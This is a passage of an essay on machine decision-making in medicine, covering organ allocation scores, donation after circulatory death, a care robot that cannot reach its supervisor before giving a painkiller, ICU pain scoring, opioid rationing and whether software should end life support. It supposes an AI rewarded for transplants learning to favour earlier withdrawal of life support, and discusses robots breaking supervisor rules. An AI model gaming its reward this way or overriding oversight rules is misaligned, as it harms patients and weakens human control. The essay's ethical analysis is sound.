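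OPTN's board made the change to get hospitals and procurement organisations to follow the list, reasoning that one headed by nearer hospitals would be easier to follow. HRSA had found that procurement organisations gave lungs to patients out of order more often after the 2023 score began. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*, the doctors and patients on OPTN's own lung committee unanimously opposed the change, fearing that more of the most urgent patients would die waiting. The board passed it as an emergency measure without the usual public comment beforehand, and it lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently. The board had a real problem to solve, because a ranking that staff ignore doesn't help the sickest patients. But giving distance more weight against urgency is a moral choice as well as a logistical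 one.

### The blood-type correction

People with type O blood can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs are also compatible with every other blood type. The first version of the score gave type O candidates too few extra points to make up for this. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) reports that type O candidates received fewer transplants after March 2023, although a simulation had predicted more. They were also waiting longer and were sicker. The simulation seems to have let candidates match with donors regardless of blood type, which would have hidden this problem.

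OPTN shortened public comment to two weeks and introduced a correction on September 27, 2023. Candidates with blood type O then received 5 points, those with type B 2.24, those with type A 0.30 and those with type AB none. The 2026 weights lowered these to 4.72 for type O, 2.11 for type B and 0.29 for type A, and left type AB at 0.

The fix took about six months, much less time than the British repairs, perhaps because the American score has parts that can be changed separately. But it may not have been enough. MLO's *Proposed scoring system may enhance equity in organ transplantation* (2024) describes an analysis from Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University that found unequal access by blood type and height. The researchers propose calculating how many donors would match a candidate on both blood type and size. If 45% of donors have a compatible blood type and 30% are the right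 size, only about 14% will meet both criteria, and awarding points separately for each can fail to reflect how small that group is.

### Where machine learning comes in

Both scores use ordinary statistical models whose factors are public, and no national system appears to let a machine-learning model rank the patients. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers going further by predicting how recipients will behave, and identifies getting more benefit from scarce organs as the main advantage. The British experience is a reason for caution, because a formula with 28 inputs was already so complicated that the way it handled cancer went unnoticed for years.

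Prediction software is now used after patients are ranked, when a surgeon has to accept or refuse an offer. Since 2023, American kidney programmes have had a tool that estimates how long a patient would wait for a better kidney and how likely the patient is to die while waiting. The surgeon still decides, but the estimate could affect many refusals.

The newest tool is a machine-learning model that predicts whether a donor in intensive care will die soon enough after life support is withdrawn for the liver to be usable. Researchers at Stanford University developed and tested it on data from more than 2,000 American donors, and reported the results in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2025. Compared with surgeons' judgement, the model cut by 60% the number of cases in which a team would have prepared for a transplant and then had to abandon it.

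### When the donor is still alive

That prediction matters because, in donation after circulatory death, the organs become unusable if the patient dies too slowly after life support is withdrawn. The donor is usually a patient with a severe brain injury who is not brain-dead. Once the family and doctors have agreed to stop life support, staff withdraw it, wait for the circulation to stop, and then observe the patient, commonly for five minutes, to make sure it does not restart. A doctor then declares death, and surgeons recover the organs.

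This happens often. In each year of the British liver scheme, surgeons recovered between 26% and 55% of the livers offered from such donors, compared with 85% to 92% from brain-dead donors. The livers recovered from such donors are also about twice as likely to fail. Even so, Richard Baker, who oversees patient safety for the transplant service, writes in the *Medical Director Bulletin* that most deceased donors in the UK now donate this way.

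The separation rule exists because the patient is alive when the planning starts. In the United States, the procurement organisation must confirm that the family has already chosen to withdraw life support before it raises donation, so that another person's need for an organ does not become a reason to stop treatment. The hospital's own team carries out the withdrawal, and nobody on the recovery team may declare death.

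The rule can fail even when everyone follows the order. In July 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services published HRSA's findings on the organisation that recovered organs in Kentucky. HRSA investigated after a case in 2021 in which a man who had taken a drug overdose showed signs of awareness as staff prepared to take his organs. He survived. HRSA reviewed 351 cases in which a family or patient had authorised donation but no transplant followed. It found worrying features in 103 (29%), including 73 patients with neurological signs that should have ruled out donation. It also found poor neurological assessments, questionable consent practices and weak coordination with the hospitals' doctors.

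HRSA added that at least 28 patients might not have been dead when procurement began. That figure is hard to interpret because preparations for this kind of donation always begin while the patient is alive. The review also covered only donations that did not go ahead, so the 29% does not apply to donors in general. The 73 cases are more troubling, because some patients improve after the decision to withdraw life support, and that decision then needs to be reconsidered. HRSA ordered the organisation to let any member of staff stop the process over a safety concern.

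### Why one system should not do both jobs

A hypothetical hospital program advises on withdrawing life support and also matches organs, with the aim of saving as many years of life as possible. A man of 40 on a ventilator has a 20% chance of surviving for another 30 years, which is 6 expected years. His organs could give four other people 5 years each, or 20 in total. The program would advise withdrawal. It would do the same if his chance of survival were 60%, because his 18 expected years would still be fewer than the 20 his organs could provide.

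Nobody would openly build that program, but engineers could produce something like it unintentionally. If they rewarded a combined system for completed transplants, it could learn that withdrawing life support earlier yields healthier organs, or that patients who die quickly make better donors, without containing any rule about sacrificing one patient for another. People face the same incentive, since US regulators judge organ procurement organisations partly by how many donors and transplants they produce.

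Two programs from the same supplier would be no safer than one if they shared their data. The program that advises on treatment should not have access to whether the patient is a registered donor or whether anyone on a waiting list would match. The program that matches organs should receive the patient's details only after the treating team has recorded its decision. The Stanford model fits this order if staff use it only after that decision is recorded. If its forecast appeared while the family was still deciding, a prediction of a quick death could make withdrawing life support look more useful.

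Completely separating treatment from donation would also be a mistake. Some people very much want to donate, and once the decision to stop treatment has been made, that wish can reasonably affect where and when staff withdraw it. The matching program also has to be updated if the patient improves. If it treated withdrawal as final, it could go on arranging organ removal from a patient who had started to wake up. Any sign of improvement should stop the matching and return the patient to the doctors who were treating them.

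## What should a robot do when a patient in pain needs a drug it may not give?

A machine looking after someone in severe pain has less time to wait for a doctor's decision than a program that matches organs. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz (2016) imagines a robot that cares for a largely immobile person at home. It prepares food, reports any decline in the person's health and tries to keep pain as low as possible, but it must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. After a very bad night, the patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot tries repeatedly to reach the supervisor, but the wireless link is down. It must either break the rule by giving the drug or leave the patient in pain.

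Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) opens with much the same problem: a cancer patient begs a robot nurse for more morphine while the doctor is unavailable. Both robots are imaginary, and Scheutz also stipulates that the drug would be harmless and that the robot has this information, which makes the rule look pointless in this case. Real opioids are seldom harmless, and sudden severe pain can be the first sign of a new illness, such as a blocked bowel, that a supervisor would want to investigate. In practice, the rule helps protect the patient from an undetected illness as well as from a wrong dose.

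### Why simple fixes fail

Scheutz, a computer scientist, considers several fixes an engineer might try. One is to give the robot a list of forbidden actions to check before it acts. If the list includes giving medication without approval, the robot may do nothing while the patient suffers. The engineer could then also forbid doing nothing and have the robot choose the best remaining action. It might help the patient into a more comfortable position, which Scheutz's robot offers to do at the start. But if everything the robot could do is on the list, the rule doesn't determine what it should do.

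In that case the robot could choose the forbidden action with the highest utility, a number that rates how well an outcome meets the robot's goals. But those goals may not reflect how serious each moral violation is, and Scheutz holds that some acts, such as killing, are wrong whatever their utility.

A more ambitious fix is a moral utility function, which counts harm and broken rules as costs. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) shows how the sums could work. A household robot finds broken glass on the floor while a person is on the phone. It can interrupt the call with a warning and then leave the glass where it is. Interrupting costs 5, there is an 80% chance that the person will still be on the phone when the robot arrives, and a discount of 0.99 per step makes later costs count slightly less. Leaving the mess for good costs 1 at every step, which adds up to 1 / (1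 − 0.99), or 100. The total is:

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 100 = 103.96

Vacuuming up the glass, or ignoring it without a warning, would cost more, so the robot interrupts.

The same method would give an answer in Scheutz's case. Suppose each minute of pain counts as 1 point of harm and giving the drug without approval counts as 60. The robot should wait if the link will be back in 20 minutes, and give the drug if it will take three hours. But the engineer chose the 60, and if it were 200 the robot would wait in both cases. The robot also has to guess when the link will return.

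Scheutz expects that such numbers will be unavailable in many real situations, and the calculation may take too long. He also sees no settled way to combine moral considerations with practical ones. For example, a robot that could carry a badly wounded person to hospital might instead call for help and wait, because carrying the person would use too much energy.

People may also dislike a robot that decides this way. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner (2018) found that people blamed a utilitarian robot, which chooses by total benefit, more than the alternatives across several dilemmas, most clearly in everyday ones.

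Scheutz concludes that the robot needs to represent duties, norms and values explicitly and reason about them, roughly as a human carer would. A carer might hand over the drug out of empathy and justify it to the supervisor afterwards. In three experiments with 3,596 people, *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* found that robots regained trust by explaining which norms and values an action had upheld. The explanations worked even when the observer disagreed with the action, but a robot could also give a persuasive justification for an overdose.

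### Moral agent or safe machine

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reply to Scheutz. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Patients' lives can depend on a heart monitor in an ICU, yet nobody expects it to reflect on what it ought to do. Engineers make dangerous machines safer by adding guards or restricting where people use them, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins would treat robots the same way. They see a machine being too complex to predict as a reason to limit where it works. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

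On this view, Scheutz's robot should either have no access to painkillers or dispense them by a fixed procedure. The robot would then face no dilemma, but the patient might still be left in pain. An engineer who denies the robot access has decided that the patient will go without painkillers whenever the link fails. That may be the right decision, but it is a moral one, and whoever makes it should be aware of that.

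*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) presents the views of several machine ethicists. Fabio Fossa argues that the need for moral machines depends on the task. If a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, giving it to an autonomous machine hands over that judgement too. Adam Poulsen would give care robots "limited moral freedom" to adapt care to a patient's values, but only in situations that people had specified beforehand. He would not extend this to surgical robots, because an ethical calculation during surgery could injure the patient. Susan and Michael Anderson would keep people involved in ethically disputed decisions. Alan Winfield, who models ethical behaviour in machines, doubts that it is wise to use such machines in the real world at all.

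The two sides are closer than they seem on pain relief. A robot with limited moral freedom and a "safe" robot with a well-designed procedure might give the same dose at the same moment. Only the first would weigh the patient's values for itself, which adds little here because Scheutz's patient has already asked for the drug. The main remaining question is whether the drug is safe to give.

### A simulated medication dilemma

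*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a simulated robot that reminds an elderly care home resident to take medicine, and whose ethics the home can adjust. When the resident acknowledges the reminder but does not take the dose, the robot can remind the resident again, record the missed dose, or alert a care worker, which overrides the resident's choice.

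Ramanayake and Nallur gave the robot four "characters", which differed in how much they favoured the resident's autonomy or wellbeing and in how much risk they accepted. The robot could break a built-in rule only if doing so fitted its character and agreed with advice from an experienced elder-care practitioner, which the researchers had stored as example cases. They tested each character on six cases, combining three kinds of medicine with either no earlier missed doses or two.

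All four versions alerted the care worker as soon as the resident did not take a medicine like insulin, where missing a dose can be fatal. For a medicine like a painkiller, when the resident had already missed two doses, one version alerted the care worker, one recorded the missed dose after a further reminder, and two kept reminding the resident. Two ethicists rated every response from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable), and 47 of the 48 ratings were 3 or higher. But the ethicists had to take the robot's character into account, so the scores partly measure whether the robot behaved consistently with its settings. One ethicist gave two versions a lower score for following the practitioner's advice although their settings strongly favoured autonomy.

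The design would work badly for Scheutz's patient. It classes painkillers as medicines with no substantial benefit or harm, the lowest of its three levels, so it would give little weight to relieving severe pain. Its rule against disobeying the user protects a resident who doesn't want a pill, but with a patient begging for morphine, the rule would favour giving as much as the patient asked for. Ramanayake and Nallur say they deliberately simplified the system and do not intend it for real use.

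### Doses authorised in advance

A more practical approach is to decide on the exception before the link fails. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) do this for a hypothetical care robot that gives critical and non-critical medication. People with a stake in the outcome discuss the conflict, and programmers turn their decision into a rule with "defeaters", conditions under which the rule no longer applies. The robot only applies the rule. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that the decision will be morally correct, but it is made and recorded before a patient is in pain.

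Scheutz's robot might follow a rule against giving painkillers without its supervisor's approval, with one exception. It could give one small dose that a doctor had authorised beforehand if neither the supervisor nor a second person had answered, the patient was fully awake and asking for relief, the patient's breathing was normal, and enough time had passed since the last dose. If the pain was new or the patient became hard to wake, the exception would no longer apply and the robot would call an ambulance.

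Hospitals already use patient-controlled analgesia, in which the patient presses a button and a pump gives a small dose, then locks for a set number of minutes. This is safe partly because a patient who becomes too drowsy stops pressing. A robot that pressed the button for the patient would remove that protection, so it would need to check the patient's wakefulness and breathing before every dose.

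Suppose the doctor has authorised four doses at least 15 minutes apart, and the link fails at 6:00 am. The robot could use all four by 6:45. That is enough if a nurse can arrive by 7:00, but if nobody comes until noon, the patient goes about five hours without another dose. A bigger allowance would shorten that wait, but the patient would receive more opioid without anyone checking for side effects or a new illness. A second person to call, on a separate phone line, is therefore more useful than a few extra doses.

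The robot also needs something to do when it may not give the drug. *When Robots Say No* (2025), which tests how robots might refuse orders, includes a robot that will not lift an overloaded crate but offers to fetch a dolly. A care robot could likewise offer to change the patient's position while it keeps calling for help. But it should not stop all medication when it loses contact, because a patient who has taken opioids for weeks could go into withdrawal. A safer default is to continue the regular prescription as long as the patient stays awake and breathes normally.

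### Assessing pain in patients who cannot speak

In intensive care there is usually a nurse nearby, so a failed link matters less. Nurses also already work within limits set by a doctor. *Management of pain and sedation in the intensive care unit* (Boncyk, Rolfsen and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which staff followed a protocol to adjust painkillers according to pain scores. Patients had less pain, spent less time on the ventilator and caught fewer infections in hospital. A machine could follow the same protocol if it had a reliable pain score, but many ICU patients, unlike Scheutz's patient, cannot say what hurts.

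According to *Metric Anatomy of Pain*, a July 2026 review, up to 70% of ICU patients cannot report their own pain. Nurses assess these patients with behavioural scales. *Person-Centred Pain Measurement in the ICU*, a study of patients with burns, describes the Behavioral Pain Scale, which gives 1 to 4 points each for facial expression, arm movements and how well the patient tolerates the ventilator. If the 82-year-old woman with pneumonia scores 3 for a fully tightened face and eyes squeezed shut, 2 for partly bent arms and 2 for occasional coughing against the ventilator, her total is 7 on a scale from 3 (no pain) to 12.

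The other main scale, the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool, adds muscle tension. *Psychometric Properties of Pain Scales in Inpatient Settings* cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 3,220 patients, in which the tool detected pain in 74.3% of patients who had it and ruled it out in 76.8% of those who did not. If 40 of 100 patients were in pain, the tool would identify about 30 of them, miss about 10, and wrongly identify about 14 of the other 60 as being in pain. A nurse who doubts a score can look again or ask the family whether the patient seems uncomfortable. A pump that relied on the score alone would undertreat the 10 and give unnecessary opioids to the 14.

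Even those figures are uncertain, because the studies had a high risk of bias and there is no independent measure of pain to check the tool against. *Evaluating pain in non-verbal critical care patients* (Afenigus, 2024) considers electronic scoring, additional physiological signs and better training as possible improvements. Software could score patients more often than a busy nurse, but if it learned from nurses' scores, it would also learn their mistakes.

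Some of those mistakes are likely to affect certain patients more than others. Boncyk and colleagues warn clinicians not to assume that a worse injury means worse pain, and note that sedation and difficulty communicating can bias treatment. They recommend validated scales partly to reduce that bias, though the scales still require judgement and two nurses may score the same patient differently. Studies have repeatedly found that Black patients in American emergency departments receive less pain relief than white patients with comparable injuries. A dosing program trained on records of such treatment could underestimate how much pain relief some patients need.

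Such a bias would be harder to detect than the one in the pandemic triage scores. Miller and colleagues could compare organ-failure scores with deaths, but there is no comparable record of pain. The best available check may be to ask patients once they wake, since ICU survivors often remember pain. This would miss patients who die or whose memories are unreliable.

### When stillness hides pain

Behavioural scales work only if the patient can move. Doctors sometimes give paralysing drugs to patients on ventilators, and a completely paralysed patient would score 1 for the face, 1 for the arms and 1 for tolerating the ventilator. The total of 3 means no pain, even if the patient is in pain. One guideline for critically ill children excludes paralysed patients because their scores would be unreliable, and *Adapting Evidence‐Based Practice Guidelines for Sedation, Analgesia, Withdrawal, and Delirium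 Assessment*, a comparison of such guidelines, lists this as a strength.

Deep sedation can have a similar effect by suppressing movement. *9.8 Sedation, scoring and management on critical care* (2024), from the UK's Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine, lists amnesia during paralysis among the reasons for giving sedatives, and lists pain relief separately. A patient who remembers nothing may still have been in pain. The 2025 American guideline puts pain relief before sedation, but *Exploring the Cognitive Phenotypes of Implementation Barriers to Analgesia and Sedation Management* reports that practice often falls short of it.

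Brain-wave recordings might help in assessing patients whose faces cannot show pain, although they measure the depth of sedation, which is different from pain. Boncyk and colleagues consider processed recordings most suitable for measuring sedation in patients whom nurses cannot assess by behaviour, including paralysed ones. Readings vary from patient to patient and are less reliable in older people, and movement can distort them.

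The Conox monitor calculates two numbers: qCON, to estimate sedation, and qNOX, to estimate how likely the patient is to respond to something painful. MedPath's *Effect of Goal-directed Analgesia and Sedation Using EEG Derived QCON/qNOX* describes a trial of the monitor in Italian ICUs in Ferrara and Naples, with a target of 174 patients. The trial was still recruiting in November 2025.

The trial's main outcome is ventilator-free days, as in ACTiVE, and its other outcomes are delirium, length of stay and sedative use, but not pain. If patients come off the ventilator sooner, it could be because staff sedated them less in response to the qCON reading. The trial could therefore succeed without showing that qNOX detects pain, and a pump that adjusted opioids by itself would need qNOX to do that.

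### The risk on the other side

A machine that gave more opioid whenever it was unsure whether a patient was in pain would miss less pain, but it could endanger the patient because opioids weaken the drive to breathe. In someone breathing without help, too large a dose causes drowsiness and then slow, shallow breaths. Carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and breathing may stop.

A ventilator hides this danger because it keeps delivering breaths, but the danger returns when staff try to wean the patient. If a pump increased the opioid every time the woman grimaced, it might weaken her breathing just as the ventilator was reducing its support. The ventilator would then restore that support, and she could stay on it for extra days even though both devices were working as designed.

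Opioids can also lower blood pressure and stop the bowel from working. Boncyk and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 patients in 14 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which those on opioid infusions had 39% higher odds of delirium. Prolonged use can lead to tolerance, withdrawal symptoms and greater sensitivity to pain. Some patients are still taking opioids when they leave, and Boncyk and colleagues also cite research in which 73% of the opioid prescriptions given to older ICU survivors at discharge were judged inappropriate.

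Untreated pain also does harm. It raises the body's demand for oxygen, can delay recovery and may contribute to chronic pain and post-traumatic stress. Giving too much pain relief and giving too little both injure patients, so neither "give more when unsure" nor "give less when unsure" is a safe rule for everyone.

### Relief while a ventilator is withdrawn

The balance changes when staff withdraw a ventilator and expect the patient to die. The patient may struggle for air, and opioids ease the feeling of breathlessness. A pump that withholds the drug from anyone taking fewer than ten breaths a minute makes sense for a patient recovering from surgery, but during ventilator withdrawal it could deny relief to someone gasping slowly. If engineers simply removed the limit, though, the pump could keep increasing the dose in a patient who showed no distress.

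What doctors may do usually depends on their intention. They may give enough of a drug to relieve suffering even if it might shorten the patient's life, but they may not give it in order to cause death. A pump has no intentions, so its rule would have to depend on things it can measure. For example, it could raise the dose only after signs of distress and stop raising it once those signs stopped. A log of every sign and dose would let others check that the pump had followed this rule.

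This approach does not have to lead to large doses. In the Wayne State trial, the algorithm reduced distress and doses. But a nurse gave every dose, and the trial excluded patients who could say how breathless they felt. Paralysing drugs would make any such rule useless, because the patient could neither breathe nor show distress. Staff therefore have to let these drugs wear off before they withdraw the ventilator.

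### Not enough for everyone

A machine might detect pain accurately but not have enough of the drug to treat it. In 2018 American hospitals ran short of injectable morphine, hydromorphone and fentanyl, largely because of production problems at Pfizer. During the pandemic, ICUs also faced shortages of sedatives. Boncyk and colleagues describe how units sedated patients more deeply and went back to benzodiazepines, an older class of sedatives that guidelines advise against because they raise the risk of delirium. Some units instead used anaesthetic gases, delivered through the ventilator.

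Suppose a unit has enough fentanyl, a strong opioid, to give 100 micrograms an hour, and four patients need 25, 50, 50 and 75. They need 200 in total, so every rule for dividing the drug leaves 100 micrograms an hour of need unmet, but the rules differ in which patients get less than they need.

| Rule | Patient needing 25 | First patient needing 50 | Second patient needing 50 | Patient needing 75 | Fully treated |
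|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal proportions | 12.5 | 25 | 25 | 37.5 | None |
| Equal amounts | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | One |
| Highest need first | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 | One |
| Smallest need first | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 | Two |

Giving everyone half their dose looks fairest, but it relieves the most pain only if half a dose gives more than two thirds of the full relief. If half a dose gives 80% of the relief, equal proportions provide the equivalent of 3.2 fully treated patients (4 × 0.8), compared with 2.8 for treating the smallest needs first and 1.8 for treating the highest needs first. If it gives only 20%, the totals are 0.8, 2.2 and 1.2, so treating the smallest needs first relieves the most pain. The relief from half a dose will vary between patients, and a program would need to estimate it before anyone could claim that the program minimises pain.

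The total also doesn't show which patients suffer. Treating the patients with the smallest need first leaves one patient with nothing, who may need 75 micrograms because of opioid tolerance after long cancer treatment. But a high dose requirement doesn't prove that someone is in more pain than the others. If the program served the highest requirement first, doctors would also have a reason to overstate their own patients' needs.

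Pandemic triage rules are little help in rationing pain relief, because they give priority to the patients most likely to survive. Under them, a dying patient would be the last to receive it, although comfort may be all that treatment can still offer. Boncyk and colleagues list seven recommendations that recur in sedation guidelines around the world, and none covers how to divide an inadequate supply.

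It makes sense to look for substitutes before rationing. If the patient who needs 75 micrograms can switch to another drug, the other three need 125, and the unit can give each of them 80% of a full dose. Boncyk and colleagues recommend combining opioids with paracetamol, anti-inflammatory drugs or nerve blocks where appropriate, which would reduce the amount of opioid each patient needs. Low doses of ketamine can also reduce the need for opioids, though it may cause nightmares and delirium.

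Software could track the stock and suggest such changes, but it would need more than a conversion table. Fentanyl is about 100 times as potent as morphine by weight, so a mistake in units could kill. Even a correct conversion could harm the woman with pneumonia if her kidneys were failing, because a breakdown product of morphine would build up, prolong her sedation and weaken her breathing.

A program that measures pain by behaviour could classify replacing a scarce opioid with a plentiful sedative as a success. The woman would stop grimacing and moving, so her pain score would fall even if she was still in pain.

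## Should the decision to stop life support ever be left to a machine?

A nurse can give the woman with pneumonia more fentanyl an hour later if a pump gives her too little, but if software turns off her ventilator too soon, she will probably die before anyone can correct the mistake. Suppose the software could forecast her recovery accurately, had good evidence of what she would have wanted, and had permission to change the ventilator's settings. Better engineering would still not settle whether it should decide for itself. One answer is to keep AI out of the decision or give it only a minor role. Another is to accept its advice but leave the decision to a doctor or a court. A third is to let it decide within limits, where people are absent, slower or demonstrably worse.

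### Talking as part of the treatment

*Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes* (Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues, 2026) presents the view of the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society of anaesthesia and intensive care. It responds to a proposal by Brender, Smith and Block for patients who can no longer decide and have left no directive. Software would search recordings of a patient's past conversations with clinicians for signs of what the patient wanted, or build a "social portrait" from purchases and social media. The software would not control treatment, but the committee still rejects the proposal "in its current form".

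Some of the committee's objections concern the evidence. Patients who know they are being recorded may hold back, and a transcript leaves out tone, pauses and facial expressions. Software that looks for a pattern could also miss the most important conversation. If a patient sounded hopeful at ten appointments and at the eleventh clearly asked for treatment to stop, the program might discount the request because it differed from the earlier conversations.

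The main objection to letting a program decide alone is that it would skip the conversation with the patient or family, which is part of treatment. This objection would hold even if the program understood every conversation and reached the same conclusion as the doctor. Italian law counts the time doctors spend communicating with patients as time of care. When a doctor listens to the daughter, explains what another week on the ventilator would involve and works out a plan with her, the doctor is already caring for both her and the patient. Clinicians often have little training in talking about death and little time for it, and a ready-made answer would give them a reason to talk even less.

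This argument is stronger against a machine that withdraws life support than against one that searches old recordings. A daughter who agrees to end her parent's life support has to live with that decision, and it may matter to her for years that someone who understood what was at stake made it with her.

The argument is weaker when there is no relationship to protect. The 78-year-old woman with dementia and septic shock had nobody to speak for her, and a hurried talk with an exhausted doctor is not good care just because both people are human. Furlan and colleagues call their view provisional and would judge each tool by whether it supports or undermines the relationship between staff and patients. A program that freed an hour for the doctor to spend with the daughter might well meet that standard.

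### Advice, with a doctor or a court deciding

On the second view, a hospital can have both a good forecast and a person who knows the patient. Software might show that people with the woman's test results recover more often than her doctor thinks, while the doctor might know that she followed her daughter with her eyes that morning, which nobody entered in the record. Prince and colleagues would leave the final responsibility with doctors or courts and want software to inform their judgement.

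Prince and colleagues argue that the software must be at least as accurate as current practice, and that hospitals outside the United States need to test it on their own patients because most training data for medical AI is American. Respect for patients' autonomy might still rule the software out if patients generally preferred a relative to decide for them, even knowing that the relative would be less accurate. But a risk of error or bias is not enough to forbid it, they argue, because the doctors it would advise also make errors and have biases.

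The weak point is that "final responsibility" may mean little in practice. Suppose the program has been right more often than the doctor for three years, and today it forecasts that the woman will die whatever anyone does. It is easier for the doctor to sign the form than to defend a hunch against that record. If doctors routinely sign, the program is in effect making the decision. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may be tempted to defer in this way, and their position depends on doctors being willing and able to disagree.

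### The case for letting the machine decide

Prince and colleagues say they are not proposing to hand these decisions to AI, but several of their points could be used to argue for it. Doctors' forecasts near the end of life are often inaccurate. Hospitals define futility differently, so similar patients receive different treatment. Unconscious bias is harder to find in a doctor than in a program that researchers can run thousands of times. If software did better on all these counts, it would be fair to ask why doctors should still make the final decision.

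Suppose doctors in a group of hospitals wrongly stop treatment for 30 of every 1,000 patients, and software would do so for 20. Leaving the decision to doctors would then mean ten more deaths per 1,000 patients. Anyone who defends that has to explain how those ten patients benefit from having a human decide, and having someone answerable for their deaths is not much of a benefit to them.

The argument that a machine should decide because a doctor is absent or delayed is weaker. Scheutz's patient suffers for every minute that the robot waits for its supervisor, but a ventilator keeps the woman alive until a doctor arrives. If she is in distress while she waits, she needs pain relief, which a machine could give within agreed limits without ending her life. Delay matters more when another patient needs the ventilator, but the reason for stopping is then rationing, not her own interests.

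The argument from better performance is more serious, but better performance is hard to demonstrate. Nobody can count the wrongful withdrawals, because the patients die whether or not the decision was right, and the specialists in Elmer and colleagues' study often disagreed about who might have recovered. Some of the 30 and the 20 withdrawals would also be wrongful only on one view of what makes a life worth prolonging.

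Even if the figures were reliable, they would not justify delegation, because a hospital could require the doctor and the software to agree before anyone stopped treatment. Wrongful withdrawals could then never exceed the software's own rate of 20 in 1,000, and they would fall further whenever the doctor caught a mistake. However, some patients would stay on treatment they did not want because either the doctor or the software had not recommended stopping. A defender of delegation would have to show that this extra treatment does more harm than the doctors' vetoes prevent.

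This reply does not address one version of the third view. A man who distrusts both his doctors and his quarrelling children might sign a directive, while well, that lets a particular program end his ventilation under conditions he has chosen. If patients' preference for human surrogates can count against using software, his settled preference for software should count as a reason to use it. He would have made the main decision himself and delegated only its application. But someone would still need to check that his condition matched the one he had in mind, and doctors' decisions already often depart from directives at this step.

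### Who would answer for the death?

*Algorithmic care* (Batôt and Belli, 2025) concludes that software can help with decisions at the end of life but cannot be a morally responsible agent, even under Peter Singer's ethics, which judges actions by their results and so might be expected to favour a machine that gets better ones. Singer sees no intrinsic moral difference between killing and letting die, and he holds clinicians responsible for the foreseeable results of what they do and of what they fail to do. When a decision will end a life, they have to ask whether it is right, all things considered, and following a protocol does not excuse them from asking.

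Batôt and Belli give the example of a University of Pennsylvania program that estimates which cancer outpatients will die within 180 days, so that doctors can discuss the patients' wishes in time. When set to alert doctors at a 40% risk, it identified only 27% of the patients who died. If a patient it missed never had that conversation, the fault might lie with the people who chose the data, the hospital that chose the threshold, or the doctor who was reassured by the absence of an alert. Batôt and Belli want hospitals to keep a traceable chain of responsibility from the data to the bedside, and clinicians to understand the program's advice well enough to defend it.

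Their warning that responsibility can be lost is fair, but it need not be lost entirely. A hospital board that let software stop ventilators by a rule would be morally responsible for the resulting deaths, whoever was legally liable. But nobody would have judged that any particular patient's treatment should stop, which is a narrower loss and perhaps a more disturbing one. Sarah Meredith was in a similar position with the British liver score. People were responsible for its formula, but her own doctors had no say.

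Batôt and Belli also argue that a preference has moral weight because a person formed it by reflection, so a statistical guess cannot replace it. This is persuasive for patients who can still reflect, or who did so before they fell ill, but less so for someone permanently unconscious who left no indication of her wishes. By their account, Singer's approach would then base the decision on the expected balance of pleasure and suffering, which is closer to something a machine could estimate. A strict consequentialist might therefore accept leaving the decision to a machine for such patients, although Batôt and Belli do not.

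### Reasons a daughter could argue with

A doctor can tell a patient's daughter why the ventilator should stop today. Prince and colleagues point out that the reasons given may not be the real ones, because doctors sometimes reach a judgement they cannot explain and supply reasons afterwards. They suggest that a program that gives no explanation but is more accurate might sometimes be the better choice.

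That trade makes sense for a diagnosis that a later test will confirm or refute, but there is no later test after life support is withdrawn. Even incomplete reasons are also useful, because the daughter can challenge them. If the doctor says that her mother no longer responds to anyone, she can reply that her mother squeezed her hand an hour ago, and the doctor can go and check. Prince and colleagues themselves report that disputes about futility often arise from poor communication about the prognosis or about whether the real reason is cost. If a program made the decision and nobody could tell which reason it was based on, those disputes would get worse.

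### Differences between doctors

Perhaps the best reason to want a machine to decide is that human decisions are inconsistent. American records of brain injuries suggest that a patient's survival may depend on which hospital the ambulance went to, which is hard to defend.

But some differences should remain. Two patients with identical scans may want opposite things, and a uniform threshold could remove variation that comes from patients' wishes as well as variation that comes from doctors. Batôt and Belli also worry about a monoculture of decision-making, in which doctors stop considering options that the software does not recommend. A hospital can reduce arbitrary differences without delegating anything to a machine, for example by asking a doctor to explain a decision that most colleagues would not have made, since a good explanation may show that the difference is not arbitrary.

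### Relieving the people who decide

Moral distress is the toll that difficult and contested decisions about patients' lives take on clinicians. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, raise the possibility that medical AI could reduce it. A doctor who has withdrawn treatment might be less troubled by the decision if a reliable program had confirmed the prognosis.

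Leaving the decision entirely to a machine might relieve the doctor's distress but could add to everyone else's. A nurse who thinks a patient may recover can argue with a doctor today, but if a machine were turning down the ventilator, she might only be able to watch. Some of the doctor's unease is also useful, because someone who dreads making a mistake may examine the patient again. Relieving distress is a good reason to share these decisions and support the people who make them, but not a good reason to replace those people with a machine.

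### Eight experiments on a robot doctor

Laakasuo and colleagues ran eight experiments, with 5,837 people in total, mainly to find out how the public would judge a robot that stops life support. They call stopping a ventilator "passive euthanasia", though they accept that this label is disputed.

In the first experiment, people read a story set in 2051 about Andy, who has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A human or robot doctor concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness, and then either turns off his ventilator or leaves it on. Each participant read one version and rated the decision from 1 to 7 on six statements, such as whether the doctor "did what was right". The table gives the difference in approval between human and machine decisions in the five experiments that used this story in comparable ways, and in the one that varied the doctor's competence.

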